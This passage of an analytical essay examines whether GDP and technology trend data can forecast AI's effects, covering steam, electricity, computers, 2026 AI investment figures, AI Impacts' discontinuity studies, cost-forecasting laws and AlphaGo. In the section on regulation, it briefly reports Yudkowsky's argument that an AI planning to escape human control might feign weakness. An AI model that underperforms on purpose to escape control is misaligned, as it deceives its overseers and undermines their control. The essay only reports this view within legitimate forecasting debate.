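Here σ is the elasticity of substitution. If a product becomes 1% cheaper relative to other products, people buy about σ% more of it relative to them. With σ = 0.5, total output rises by 0.2%. With σ = 1, where Hulten's rule is exact in this economy, it rises by 0.7%. With σ = 2, it doubles. Salt has become almost free and nobody buys a thousand times as much of it, but people have found uses for enormous amounts of cheap computing. So someone who knew an industry's present sales and its future productivity would still have to work out what people would do with the product.

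### Steam engines and British growth

In an essay for Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander pretends to look for the Industrial Revolution in a graph of British GDP and finds only "a nice smooth exponential curve". The curve is smooth but not strictly exponential, because the growth rate rose fourfold. Crafts (2003), in *Steam as a General Purpose Technology*, puts British growth at 0.6% a year in 1760–80, 1.7% in 1780–1831 and 2.4% in 1831–73. The doubling time therefore fell from 116 years to 29, which was an enormous change by earlier standards but took about a century.

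James Watt patented his improved steam engine in 1769. The economic historian Nicholas Crafts estimated how much steam had added to growth in output per worker by 1769 and in each later period. He counted the gains from workers having more engines and from each engine's power becoming cheaper. In 1900 prices, a year's use of one horsepower cost £7.9 in 1870 and £4.0 in 1910. British industry had about 9.7 million steam horsepower in 1910, so the saving came to nearly £38 million, or 1.8% of GDP. Spread over forty years, that is about 0.05 percentage points of growth a year.

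The table gives his totals for steam, including railways, next to figures for American information technology that he took from the economists Stephen Oliner and Daniel Sichel.

| Technology | Period | Percentage points added to yearly growth of labour productivity |
|---|---|---|
| Steam, Britain | 1760–1800 | 0.01 |
| Steam, Britain | 1800–30 | 0.02 |
| Steam, Britain | 1830–50 | 0.20 |
| Steam, Britain | 1850–70 | 0.38 |
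| Steam, Britain | 1870–1910 | 0.21 |
| Computers, software and telecoms, US | 1974–90 | 0.68 |
| Computers, software and telecoms, US | 1991–95 | 0.87 |
| Computers, software and telecoms, US | 1996–2001 | 1.79 |

Steam raised British output per worker by about 1% in total over the seventy years to 1830, then by about another 20% over the next eighty. Someone in 1790 with perfect GDP figures would have had almost no chance of noticing the steam engine in them, even though engines had been pumping water out of mines since the early 1700s.

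Early steam power was too expensive to spread quickly. Newcomen's engines, which came before Watt's, burned about fifteen times as much coal for the same work as the best engines of the early twentieth century. Many mills could get power more cheaply from a river. Steam did not supply as much power as water until 1830, when steam engines made up about 1.5% of the country's capital stock. High-pressure engines then made steam much cheaper, but in 1870 mines and cotton mills still used almost half of all steam power, and most farms and offices used none.

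Railways affected growth much sooner. The Liverpool and Manchester line opened in 1830, and between 1830 and 1850 railways added 0.16 percentage points a year to productivity growth, four times as much as all stationary engines. By 1855 the capital invested in them equalled 30% of GDP. So an invention can serve a small market for decades, then affect growth fairly quickly once engineers find a use that attracts huge investment.

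These estimates leave out some of steam's effects. Cheap power helped manufacturers gather in large towns, and steamships made it easier for countries to specialise. Crafts thinks such effects were negligible before 1850 but perhaps important later, which would make the delay even clearer. He also doesn't try to calculate how fast Britain would have grown without steam, since mill owners might have built more water wheels and investors more canals.

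*Productivity Growth in the Industrial Revolution* (Crafts 2004) attributes the whole acceleration in output per worker to better technology, including the technology built into new machines. But the acceleration came from many inventions, and the most famous one contributed very little at first.

The curve also looks smooth partly because of later research. Britain had no official GDP figures in 1800, so historians have reconstructed them. Charles Feinstein's 1981 estimates showed total factor productivity growth jumping from 0.2% a year before 1800 to 1.3% in 1800–1830, then falling to 0.8%. In the newer figures that Crafts uses, it averages 0.3% in 1780–1831 and 0.75% for most of the rest of the century. A forecaster could therefore have described the Industrial Revolution as a sudden surge if writing in 1985, but as a gradual change if writing in 2005.

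### Electric motors and computers

Thomas Edison opened his first commercial power station in New York in 1882. In *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), the economic historian Paul David found that in 1899 electric motors still supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories, and only about 3% of homes had electric light.

Factory owners took a long time to learn how to use electric motors. In a steam-powered factory, one large engine usually turned a long shaft under the ceiling, and leather belts carried power from the shaft to each machine. At first, many owners replaced the engine with a large electric motor and kept the shafts and belts, which saved them very little. The greater gain came from giving each machine its own small motor. Owners could then put machines in the order workers needed them, build lighter factories on a single floor, and stop one machine without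 stopping the rest. But this usually meant building a new factory, and most owners already had a steam-powered one that worked well. Productivity in manufacturing rose sharply in the 1920s, about forty years after the first power stations.

Computers were already adding to measured productivity growth in 1987, when Robert Solow joked that you could see the computer age everywhere except in the productivity statistics. According to the table, information technology added 0.68 percentage points a year to American labour productivity growth in 1974–90. That was half of the total 1.36% and nearly twice what steam added at its peak. Growth looked disappointing because everything else combined added only 0.68 points.

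In 1996–2001, labour productivity grew by 2.43% a year. Information technology contributed 1.79 percentage points of that, and everything else contributed 0.64, slightly less than before. Information technology therefore explains the whole acceleration, but only separate figures for it reveal this. Someone with only the total would have seen weak growth followed by strong growth, and would have had no reason to credit information technology rather than, say, lower taxes.

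Crafts suspects the real paradox is that people expected so much of computers so soon. He adds that the comparison with steam is a little unfair, because American statisticians adjust computer prices for improvements in quality and nobody did this for steam engines. The adjustment accounts for a little under 0.2 percentage points a year, so computers would still have contributed more than steam without it.

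The boom didn't last, and American labour productivity grew by only 1.5% a year between 2007 and 2019, according to The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026). During those years the smartphone spread from a few enthusiasts to most of the population.

### The J-curve and the price of light

A new technology can lower measured productivity for a while before raising it. Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson call this pattern the productivity J-curve.

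Suppose a firm has 100 workers who produce $10 million worth of goods a year. It buys new software and asks five of them to spend a year reorganising how the firm works. Sales fall to $9.5 million. Statisticians don't count the reorganisation as output, so measured productivity falls by 5%. The next year the five go back to making goods, and the new methods let all 100 workers produce $11 million worth. Measured productivity rises by 16%, but this gain is partly a return on the previous year's reorganisation, which the statistics didn't count as an investment.

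Brynjolfsson and his co-authors estimated how much of this hidden investment had accompanied computers and software, and concluded that by the end of 2017 American total factor productivity was about 16% higher than the official figures. Their estimate depends on a model that infers the value of the hidden investment from the stock-market value of firms. If they are right, a forecaster who sees productivity falling can't tell whether firms are in trouble or preparing for something large.

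Some gains never appear in the official figures. William Nordhaus collected evidence on the cost of light from open fires to modern bulbs. He calculated that in 1800 a worker needed more than five hours of work to buy as much candlelight as a 60-watt incandescent bulb gives in an hour and a quarter. By 1992, less than half a second of work was enough. Official price indices missed nearly all of this because they tracked the price of candles, then gas, then electricity and bulbs, without comparing how much light people got from each. They overstated the rise in the price of light since 1800 by a factor of roughly a thousand.

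The error for light alone has only a modest effect on GDP. If households always spent 1% of their income on light, correcting a thousandfold error would raise the growth of total output over those two centuries by about 7%. But Nordhaus thought the figures had missed similar improvements in many other products. GDP barely reflected one of the largest price falls in history, so it isn't a good guide to how far a new technology will change people's lives.

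### What AI has added to American GDP

AI can raise GDP before anyone has made good use of it. When an American company builds a data centre, the work counts towards GDP straight away, even if the building later stands empty. If AI helps people produce more, that shows up later as higher productivity. Economists have several estimates of how much the spending has added to GDP, but they know much less about how much the use of AI has added.

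Torsten Slok, chief economist at the asset manager Apollo, thinks AI-related investment has added about 1.3 percentage points to recent American growth, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Economist Says AI Investment Added 1.3 Percentage Points to U.S. Growth* (2026). The economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026, its fastest pace in three years, according to The Standard's *US third-quarter GDP growth revised sharply higher* (2026). Business spending on equipment rose at a rate of 21.8%.

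Much of that equipment is imported, so it adds nothing to American GDP. If a company spends $100 million on a data centre and $60 million of that goes on imported chips, American GDP rises by $40 million. Statisticians record the full $100 million as investment and then subtract the $60 million as imports. *Импорт оборудования для ИИ в третьем квартале снизил рост ВВП США* (2026), a report in the Russian newspaper Kommersant, cites an estimate by analysts at the firm Euler that imports of AI equipment took about 1.5 points off American growth in the third quarter. The report wrongly concludes that AI is holding back growth, since the subtraction only cancels equipment that the statisticians have already added elsewhere. Euler's 1.5 and Slok's 1.3 come from different analysts and measure different things, so subtracting one from the other does not give AI's net contribution.

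AI projects also compete with other projects for workers and money. The National Memo's *Third-Quarter Growth Driven By AI Bubble Still Leaves Economy Vulnerable* attributes nearly all of the growth in investment to AI, and notes that construction of business premises other than data centres has been falling since the start of 2025. Spending on other kinds of equipment has barely risen in two years. But AI has also pushed up share prices, and richer households have been spending some of their gains. To find the net effect, an economist would have to estimate what builders, lenders and shareholders would have done without AI, which is the same difficulty Crafts had with steam.

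American productivity figures show no clear sign of AI. Output per hour rose by 2.1% over the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* (2026). It had risen by 3.2% in 2024 and 2.3% in 2025, according to the revised figures in Parkiet's *W USA zmniejsza się presja inflacyjna związana z płacami* (2026), a Polish report on the same data. So productivity growth has slowed slightly during the AI boom. It has still averaged 2.2% a year since late 2019, compared with 1.5% in the twelve years before, but that average includes three years before the release of ChatGPT and a pandemic that changed how millions of people worked.

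All these figures measure productivity as a whole, whatever its causes. A rough calculation shows how hard it would be to see AI's effect in them. Suppose AI has saved American workers 2% of their hours over three years, and they have used the time to produce more. Workers receive about 53% of output, so total output is about 1% higher than it would have been, or 0.35% a year, which is about what steam added at its peak. But in November 2026 statisticians raised their estimate of a single quarter's growth from 3.4% to 4.3%, a revision more than twice as large. Growth had been only 0.2% in the last quarter of 2025, according to a chart in *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (Brown, 2026). With swings of this size, an economist would need years of data to find even a real effect of 0.35 points.

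### Regulation and slow adoption

Eliezer Yudkowsky doesn't expect GDP to give any warning of superintelligent AI. In 2021, his main forecast was that growth would stay near 5% a year until a superintelligent AI killed everyone within seconds, so there would never be a year of spectacular growth to measure. He thinks that laws, official approvals and slow-moving large organisations keep growth steady, and that AI will not change this until it is powerful enough to ignore them.

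Vaccines were one of his examples. Researchers designed a Covid-19 vaccine within days, but trials, approval and manufacturing took nearly all of the following year. An AI that can design a vaccine in an hour would save almost no time. An AI that translates perfectly would remove the language barrier to hiring people abroad, but companies would still need visas for them. Robots that build houses well would make little difference if builders can't get permission to put up houses. Yudkowsky has said, in earnest according to Astral Codex Ten, that AI might destroy the world before an ordinary person can buy a self-driving car, because car makers need government approval and the AI doesn't.

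He gives two other reasons why abilities might not appear in GDP. Developers may have a prototype far ahead of anything on sale. And an AI that planned to escape human control might pretend to be weaker than it was, so that its owners would use it less than they could.

Economists who don't share Yudkowsky's fears have made a similar point about the past. Eli Dourado's *Heretical Thoughts on AI* argues that growth has been slow despite impressive computers because the greatest obstacles in housing, energy, transport and medicine had little to do with computing. The cost of a clinical trial, for example, has risen from $10,000 per patient to $500,000. Baqaee and Farhi find more generally that industries whose productivity rises slowly take up a growing share of spending, which took about 20 percentage points off total American productivity growth between 1948 and 2014.

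Paul Christiano replied that much of the economy doesn't work like housing or medicine, including factories, solar panels, robots, semiconductors, mining equipment, power lines and everything that goes into data centres. Some governments might refuse to let companies build these quickly, but he thought it unlikely that all would. He also didn't think most people had to adopt AI before it could affect GDP. Google was already about 1% of the American economy, and he could imagine Google and its peers growing to 10 or 20%.

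The simple economy from earlier can be used to estimate how large the lightly regulated part would have to be for Christiano's doubling. Suppose AI makes some industries almost infinitely productive, regulation keeps it out of the rest, and σ is 0.5, so people don't greatly change what they buy. If AI can enter industries that make up 20% of sales, total output rises to 1 ÷ 0.8², or 1.56 times its old level. Spread over four years, this would be growth of nearly 12% a year, faster than the world economy has ever grown but still short of a doubling. For output to double, AI has to be able to transform at least 29% of the economy. Manufacturing alone makes up only about a tenth of American GDP, but about a quarter of China's. With σ above 1, output would have no upper limit, because people would spend more and more of their income on the cheap products.

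So Yudkowsky is right that regulation can keep output from doubling, but to keep growth near 5%, regulation would have to shut AI out of almost everything. This also explains why he and Christiano could agree on a test. Christiano thought it very likely that there would be a year of 10% world growth before any catastrophe. Yudkowsky said that such a year would look much more like Christiano's forecast than his own, as long as it wasn't just a recovery from a slump. A year like that could come at any time and favor Christiano, but the test can favor Yudkowsky only if the world ends without one.

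The investment boom of 2026 fits Christiano's list of industries well. Companies have built data centres very quickly while other construction has shrunk, and he suggested in 2021 that steel production might stagnate as manufacturers switched to computers. But so far the growth comes from building AI, not from the work that AI does. Yudkowsky accepted that heavy spending on AI could add hundreds of billions of dollars to world GDP, so the boom isn't much evidence against him. Both would also have predicted world growth of about 3% a year at this stage.

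### What a smooth total is good for

None of these cases gives any help with question (a), the mechanism, since many other causes could have produced the same growth.

On question (b), the date, each invention showed up in GDP only after it had arrived. Steam engines took more than a century from the first commercial models to make a clear difference, and electric power took about forty years. Spending on railways and AI entered GDP before most of the benefits did, but investors had to know about these technologies before they could fund them. In 1845, people could have learned far more about railways from a railway company's prospectus than from national output.

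Trend-followers have the most to say about question (c), the size and suddenness of the effect. They can argue that forecasting effects doesn't require knowing their causes. Someone in 1882 who knew nothing about motors, but knew how slowly steam had changed the British economy, might have guessed that electricity would make no visible difference to growth for decades and then add perhaps half a point a year. This would have been a better forecast than most engineers could have made from the theory of electricity. Christiano defends gradualism in a similar way. According to Astral Codex Ten, he offers to predict AI's effects in dollars, jobs or any other measure Yudkowsky prefers, and expects gradual change in all of them.

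Growth can also stay steady while the technologies behind it change. Crafts finds little support for some economists' view that British growth faltered in the late nineteenth century because steam was running out of new uses and electricity wasn't ready. Steam's contribution to annual total factor productivity growth was only about 0.1 percentage points lower after 1870, and total factor productivity grew by 0.75% a year in 1873–99, the same as in 1831–73. His figure for 1899–1913 is close to zero, but he thinks the choice of end years exaggerates the fall.

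In a comment that Alexander discusses, the writer Gwern describes progress as a stack of S-shaped curves. Each technology improves slowly, then quickly, then slowly again, and overall progress continues only if somebody finds the next technology in time. On this view, a continuing trend is informative because it could have stopped. Alexander thinks this is a good point but that it doesn't undermine Christiano's forecast. If new technologies have arrived in time for two hundred years, that is a reason to expect another, even if nobody can say what it will be.

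The record is less helpful if the next technology replaces workers, as Hanson imagined. Training people to use steam engines, motors and computers and rebuilding their workplaces took decades. An AI that could do this work itself would remove the main cause of the delays.

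## How often new technologies break established trends

A curve for a single task or product, such as the fastest Atlantic crossing or the price of a solar panel, averages over much less than GDP does, so a new mechanism can change it within a year. Christiano's argument for gradual AI progress depends on such jumps being rare. Shah's starting estimate of 5% was hypothetical, so anyone who wants to use his method needs a measured rate to replace it.

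### Turning a jump into years

AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI may develop, spent several years looking for jumps in the history of technology. Its researchers call a jump a discontinuity and measure it in years of progress at the earlier rate. In an example from AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, a measure had been rising by 2 units a year and stood at 600 five years ago. A new machine now takes it to 800. The 200-unit gain equals 100 years of progress at the old rate, but five years have passed, so the discontinuity is 95 years. If the old trend was exponential, the researchers count doublings instead of units.

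They judged by eye whether a trend was linear or exponential and where it began. They called a jump large if it equaled at least a hundred years of progress at the previous rate, and robust if it clearly departed from an established trend, since new points often miss a line drawn through sparse or noisy data.

The researchers chose their trends non-randomly, by collecting about ninety suggestions of abrupt change from friends, readers, social media and people hoping for a cash reward, and by searching Google Images for steep graphs. They then looked for historical data on a natural measure of each technology, and dropped or postponed many cases because they lacked data. They avoided measures contrived to show a jump, such as seltzer deliveries to one researcher's street after her household found a cheap supplier.

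### Ten large jumps

Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, reports the results for 37 or 38 trends (her text gives both numbers). Ten events caused large, robust jumps:

| Event | Measure | Change in the record |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, 2650 BC | Tallest structure | 13 to 62.5 metres |
| SS *Great Eastern*, 1858 | Largest ship | About five times the previous weight |
| First Atlantic telegraph, 1858 | Time to send a short message | Over a week to a few hours |
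| Second Atlantic telegraph, 1866 | Time to send a short message | Much faster again |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Greatest altitude reached | About 1 mile to 25 miles |
| First non-stop Atlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of crossing | About four times the fastest liner |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Longest bridge span | Nearly doubled |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive energy per kilogram, relative to TNT | Under 2 to about 4,500 |
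| Intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of a military payload across the Atlantic | Moscow to New York in 24 minutes instead of 14 hours |
| A ceramic superconductor, 1987 | Warmest temperature without electrical resistance | About 30 to over 90 kelvin |

In six of the ten jumps, people did an old job by a new method. They sent messages by wire, flew or fired missiles across the ocean, split atoms, or conducted electricity through a ceramic instead of a metal alloy. The other four came from making familiar things unusually large or powerful. The *Great Eastern* never filled its cargo holds and lost money for years. The German army built the Paris Gun to frighten Parisians, and it was a poor weapon otherwise. These two jumps reflect what a few people were willing to pay for more than what engineers had discovered.

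Some of the jumps appeared because a steady trend crossed a threshold. The Wright brothers' first aeroplane could reach about 30 miles an hour, roughly the average speed of the fastest liner in 1909. Aeroplanes became faster and flew further every year, but this had no effect on the record for crossing the Atlantic until one could fly about 1,600 miles without stopping. By then aeroplanes were far faster than ships, so the record jumped. Ballistic missiles are an even clearer case, because they have no power for most of their flight and must start at about 7,000 knots to cross the ocean at all. Grace thinks that someone watching rocket speeds rise could have predicted the jump. That person would have needed only a growth curve and some publicly known physics.

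Several famous inventions caused no clear jump in established trends. Grace's colleagues found none in American syphilis deaths when penicillin arrived, partly because an earlier drug had already greatly improved treatment. AlexNet, the image-recognition network that Christiano's side compares to the first flight, was only a few years ahead of a very short trend. Chess programs improved so smoothly that a point four years ahead of the trend in 2008 stands out on the graph.

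AI Impacts (2015) found at least one large, robust jump in about 32% of the trends it studied. The average trend had about one such jump per thousand years, but these jumps accounted for about 14% of its total progress. AI Impacts treats its results as only a loose upper bound on how often jumps occur in similar trends, because its researchers had gone looking for jumps.

Trends in product features, such as the size of a ship or the firing rate of a gun, had an average of two large jumps each, compared with 0.3 for all other trends. Only three measures were meant to capture overall value after costs, and none of them jumped. This fits Christiano's view that progress is smoother in whatever people are really paying for. However, three cases are very few, and Grace warns that these were especially hard to measure.

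### The atomic bomb by weight and by cost

Engineers rate an explosive by the weight of TNT that would do the same job. Gunpowder scores about 0.5, and by the early 1940s the best chemical explosive scored just under 2. That is roughly two doublings in a thousand years, or 500 years per doubling. Fat Man, the bomb dropped on Nagasaki, scored about 4,500. The jump was therefore worth

log₂(4,500 ÷ 2) ≈ 11.1 doublings, and 11.1 × 500 ≈ 5,600 years

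AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* puts the jump at about 7,000 years. The difference comes from rounding, since AI Impacts' *The Biggest Technological Leaps* counts slightly fewer than two doublings in 1,100 years. A straight line through the same rounded figures would rise by 1.5 points per thousand years, which would make the bomb three million years early. The number of years depends enormously on the curve, but the jump is large on any sensible one.

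This jump came from the difference between the energy in atomic nuclei and the energy in chemical bonds, not directly from the chain reaction. Grace (2015) points out in *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity* that Yudkowsky's uranium pile illustrates a different event, a sudden change within one pile that could have happened even if bombs had improved gradually.

AI Impacts found no clear sign that nuclear weapons at first made explosive force cheaper. In 2014 dollars, TNT cost about $10,400 a ton in 1920. An early atomic bomb cost about $335 million to make and had the force of 20,000 tons of TNT, or about $16,800 per ton. Dividing the whole cost of the Manhattan Project among the nine bombs built by the end of 1946 raises that to $111,000 per ton. The comparison slightly favors TNT, because its price leaves out casings and fuses. Nuclear weapons were probably cheaper decades later, since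 an American plan for 3,000 new weapons implies about $400 per ton.

A forecaster who extended a curve of cost per ton in 1940 might have been about right for 1946, but would still have been astonished by Hiroshima, because cost per ton doesn't measure whether one aeroplane can destroy a city.

### Sempere's fifty technologies

Nuño Sempere, a forecasting researcher, wanted a sample of technologies that hadn't been selected for having discontinuities. For *A prior for technological discontinuities*, he took 50 from a Wikipedia list of histories of technology, including candle making and radar. He read a little about each and judged that 19 had a discontinuity, 13 might have had one and 18 probably hadn't. He considered the discontinuity big in 12 of the 50 (24%), including aviation, printing, aluminium, radio and nuclear technology.

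Sempere cited this list under the 2021 debate because the 5% that people kept mentioning seemed much too low to him. But his 24% is an estimate of how often a field has a big jump at some point in its history, which can span centuries. Shah's hypothetical 5% was for a sudden, enormous effect on the world. Radios can become much cheaper in a few years without having such an effect.

Sempere's results are also hard to compare with AI Impacts' 32%. AI Impacts started with cases where it already suspected a jump and then required numerical evidence, while Sempere started with an ordinary list of technologies and relied on his own judgement. He suspected that his interest in jumps made him see too many. He guessed that about a third of his 12 big cases would pass AI Impacts' stricter test, which would leave 4 out of 50, or 8%. One of AI Impacts' investigators compared the two lists and found eight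 technologies on both. AI Impacts had found jumps in three of them, all large and robust.

Sempere and Grace judge printing by different standards. Sempere counts Gutenberg's press as a big jump. Grace agrees that books seem to have become much cheaper after it, but she doesn't trust the data enough to call that fall robust, and prices had apparently fallen by a similar amount after the earlier switch from parchment to paper. Sempere thinks her standard excludes real jumps that were poorly recorded. A reader made the opposite complaint about Sempere's entry for the transistor. Sempere meant the type that engineers invented in 1959 and that later made integrated circuits possible, but computing power per dollar kept growing at almost the same pace when it was invented.

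The two results agree closely when converted to yearly rates. Among technologies that had a big jump, Sempere found that the jump came an average of 88 years after 1750 or after the technology began, whichever was later. That is a rate of about 1% a year. If only one technology in ten ever has a large, robust jump, the overall rate is about 0.1% a year, the same as AI Impacts' figure. Both estimates rest on loose measurements, so some of this agreement is probably luck.

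### Moore's law and Wright's law

Most forecasters want to know whether a trend will continue for the next ten or twenty years, and they can't tell from a count of jumps how wrong an ordinary forecast will be. Statisticians have tested such forecasts by hindcasting. Like Hanson and Roodman, they forecast from data up to some past date and compare the result with what happened next.

They have mainly tested two rules. Moore's law began as a prediction about the number of transistors on a chip, but in its general form the cost of a technology falls by a constant percentage each year. Under Wright's law, which Theodore Wright proposed for aeroplanes in 1936, cost falls by a constant percentage each time the total number ever produced doubles:

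Moore: cost = constant × e^(−m × time)

Wright: cost = constant × (total production)^(−w)

Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, tested these and several other rules on 62 technologies, from beer to computer memory. Wright's law gave the best forecasts, but Moore's law was nearly as good. The engineer Devendra Sahal had already explained why the two laws might be hard to tell apart. If production rises by 30% a year and each doubling of production cuts the cost by 20%, the cost falls by about 8% every year, just as it would under Moore's law. Nagy and colleagues found that total production had grown roughly exponentially in almost every case.

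*How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) later found that when one rule was badly wrong, the other was usually wrong in the same direction and by a similar amount. Using both therefore gives a forecaster little protection against large errors.

### How the error grows

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, asked how large the errors of Moore's law should be. They treated cost as a random walk with drift:

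log cost this year = log cost last year + drift + random shock

The drift is the usual yearly improvement. In the older approach, a forecaster draws a line through the data and treats an unusual year as a temporary departure from it. In a random walk nothing pulls the cost back to the line, so a bad year raises every later forecast. For a forecast τ years ahead, using the last m yearly changes, the expected squared error is

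(m − 1)/(m − 3) × (τ + τ²/m) × (size of a typical yearly shock)²

The τ term comes from new shocks, which accumulate every year. The τ²/m term comes from error in the estimated drift, whose effect grows with the length of the forecast. With five past changes, a typical error is about 1.5 yearly shocks one year ahead and 14 twenty years ahead. With sixteen, the twenty-year error falls to about 7.

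Doyne Farmer and François Lafond checked this formula against more than 6,000 forecasts for 53 technologies. The errors grew with time much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted, apparently because shocks come in runs, so a year of unusually fast progress tends to be followed by another. When they allowed for this, the model fitted well at almost every horizon up to twenty years.

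They then applied it to solar panels, which cost $0.82 per watt in 2013. The price had been falling by about 10% a year, with typical yearly shocks of 15%. If the trend continued, panels would cost about $0.15 per watt in 2030. With the correction for runs of shocks, one standard deviation in the 2030 forecast is a factor of about 2.8 in either direction. A price of $0.82 would be 1.65 standard deviations above the forecast, so there is about a 5% chance that panels would be no cheaper in 2030 than in 2013.

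The forecast has done well so far. The trend implied a price of about 30 cents in 2023. Terzi and Nicoli (2026), in *From Sputnik to Starship*, give the actual price that year as 31 cents, or about 24 cents in 2013 money. Farmer and Lafond made the forecast without using any information about how solar panels work.

Their data contain several breaks where a trend changed, and they concluded that these were neither large nor common enough to ruin the forecasts. But a break can matter a lot in a particular case. Alessio Terzi and Francesco Nicoli found that the average cost of sending a kilogram into orbit fell from about $87,000 in 1960 to under $3,900 in 2025, in 2024 dollars. Wright's law fits this record well, with costs falling about 21% each time the total payload doubled. However, a statistical test shows a break in 2010, the year SpaceX introduced its Falcon 9 rocket. When Terzi and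 Nicoli fitted the curve only to data up to 2015 and forecast the next ten years, it correctly predicted a decline, but actual costs fell faster than forecast under all their scenarios.

### AlphaGo

The most disputed AI case is AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, in 2016. Yudkowsky thinks someone with Christiano's views should have found the win very surprising. In the 2021 conversation with Yudkowsky and Cotra, Christiano at first disagreed and tried to work out how far ahead of the trend the program had been.

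Go players measure differences in strength in stones, the handicap given to the weaker player. According to Christiano, Go programs improved by about one stone a year from 1980 to 2015. An early version of AlphaGo was four or five stones stronger than the best programs of four years before, and about one of those stones came from using more computing power during play. On these numbers, it was hardly ahead of the trend. It then became stronger very quickly as DeepMind added computing power and improved the design.

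A later version, AlphaGo Zero, is harder to explain in this way. Christiano switched to Elo ratings, a scale based on how often one player beats another. Programs had gained about 200 points a year, and AlphaGo Zero was about 3,200 points above the best program of 2012. That is 16 years of progress in about five, or 11 years ahead of the trend. He subtracted at least two years for faster hardware and some more for a testing method that exaggerates the strength of the best programs. He had initially conceded a lead of about five years, and his final best guess was ten.

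Yudkowsky suspected that somebody had looked after the fact for a measure on which the result seemed predictable. He remembered the step from a good amateur to a top professional as an enormous leap to make in four years. Christiano replied that his graph dated from 2014, before the event. This is a good answer to the suspicion of hindsight, but Christiano's revisions moved him closer to Yudkowsky's position.

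Christiano's other explanation was that hardly anyone had invested in Go programs before, and DeepMind put more engineering into its first version than any earlier team had. A commenter on Sempere's list also called AlphaGo a jump in spending, which he thought quite different from a jump in technology because forecasters can model spending separately. Another commenter answered that several of AI Impacts' historical jumps had also come from sudden spending. Someone who knew about DeepMind's budget might well have predicted a strong program, but a forecaster with only the curve of Go strength would have been wrong by about ten years, whatever the cause. Sempere's earlier study *Discontinuous Progress* reports that AI Impacts had considered Go, adjusted for hardware, a particularly important case to check.

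Ten years would only just count as a moderate jump by AI Impacts' standard, partly because Go programs were already improving fast. A tenfold improvement would have equaled about 1,700 years of progress for chemical explosives, but less than five years for transistors, whose cost fell by about 40% a year. In a field improving as fast as AI, a program could surprise everybody and still be only a few years ahead of the trend.

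### Smooth measures and missing failures

Yudkowsky's suspicion about Go applies to the whole method. He said one could surely draw a graph on which even nuclear weapons look like business as usual, for instance by plotting destruction per dollar of the whole industry's spending. The cost figures above show that he was nearly right. A commenter on Sempere's list objected that anything looks continuous with enough hindsight, including an epidemic, since the number of cases follows a smooth line. He thought it more useful to ask whether events were sudden for the people who had to respond. European shipbuilding, for example, may have progressed gradually, but the Aztecs could not observe that progress.

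The choice of curve creates the same problem. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* counts eleven jumps in the tonnage of the Royal Navy's largest warships between 1637 and 1876, and six in their displacement, if the normal trend is linear or exponential. If the trend is hyperbolic, none of these jumps equals more than ten years of progress along it. The jump for the *Great Eastern* shrinks from about 400 years of progress to between 11 and 13. But the hyperbolic curve implies infinitely large ships soon after the *Great Eastern*, and nobody built a larger ship for about forty years.

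Sempere replied that he hadn't smoothed everything away, since he had called 12 of his 50 cases big. AI Impacts was also looking for jumps, which should bias its results toward finding them. Farmer and Lafond's hindcasts are a better answer because they used the same measure for every technology and fitted it only to earlier data, so they couldn't adjust it to suit the outcome. But they measured unit cost, and the atomic bomb caused no obvious jump in cost. Their finding that costs are fairly predictable doesn't show that power or speed is predictable too.

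Another weakness is that long records come from technologies that survived. Nagy and colleagues needed at least ten unbroken years of data, so a product that failed after six years couldn't qualify. Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies and dropped 13 that showed no clear improvement, including nuclear electricity, whose cost had been rising. They made that choice using the complete records, whereas a forecaster in 1975 would not have known which technologies to leave out.

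They report that removing various parts of the data made little difference to their results. Their method also produces a range of outcomes, with some probability that costs rise. This is a reasonable defence of their error estimates for technologies already in use, but it doesn't help with a new mechanism, which starts a new record. Steamship prices, for example, can fall smoothly even while passengers are switching to aeroplanes. AI Impacts partly avoided this problem by following tasks instead of products. Four of its ten large jumps came from moving people, weapons or messages across the Atlantic, where each new method entered the same chart as the one it replaced.

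### A technology outside the sample

The 32% and the 24% are chances that a jump happens at some time in a long history, most of which will be irrelevant to AGI. The 0.1% is the chance for a single year. AGI is in nobody's data, but if it corresponds to some level of ability on a rising curve, it makes more sense to ask how often a trend passes a given level in a jump. Grace's estimate is about 14%, the share of progress that came from large jumps. This is higher than the yearly rate would suggest because each jump contains so much progress. It is probably too high for technology in general, because her sample favoured jumps.

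Carl Shulman made a similar argument later in the conversation between Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky. He thought researchers were disproportionately likely to pass any given milestone during an unusually favourable jump, but would still usually pass it without one. He also objected to assuming that a huge algorithmic leap would arrive just as AI began to speed up its own development, since that would be two unusual events at once. This objection is weaker if the leap starts the speed-up, as Yudkowsky believes.

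For AI, Sempere used what he knew of the field to raise the chance of a large, robust jump from his base rate of about 10% to about 30%, though he admitted that he had no principled way of choosing the number. Bensinger thinks such forecasts should rest almost entirely on this kind of specific knowledge. The evidence on measures gives him some support, because the base rate depends on which reference class a forecaster chooses for AGI. Jumps are rare if the forecaster treats AGI as a fall in the cost of intellectual work, but common if they treat it as a machine crossing a threshold, like the first aeroplane able to reach Ireland.

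A base rate of jumps also gives very little information about their size. The Pyramid of Djoser and the first atomic bombs each count as one of ten large jumps, but the pyramid was about five times as tall as any earlier structure, while the bombs were more than two thousand times as powerful, per kilogram, as any earlier explosive.

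## How well forecasts from technical knowledge have done

Forecasters could not have predicted the atomic bomb's power from the record of earlier explosives, and Bensinger thinks forecasters should reason from physics instead. But some of the best physicists made forecasts about atomic energy that were badly wrong.

### From moonshine to a memorandum

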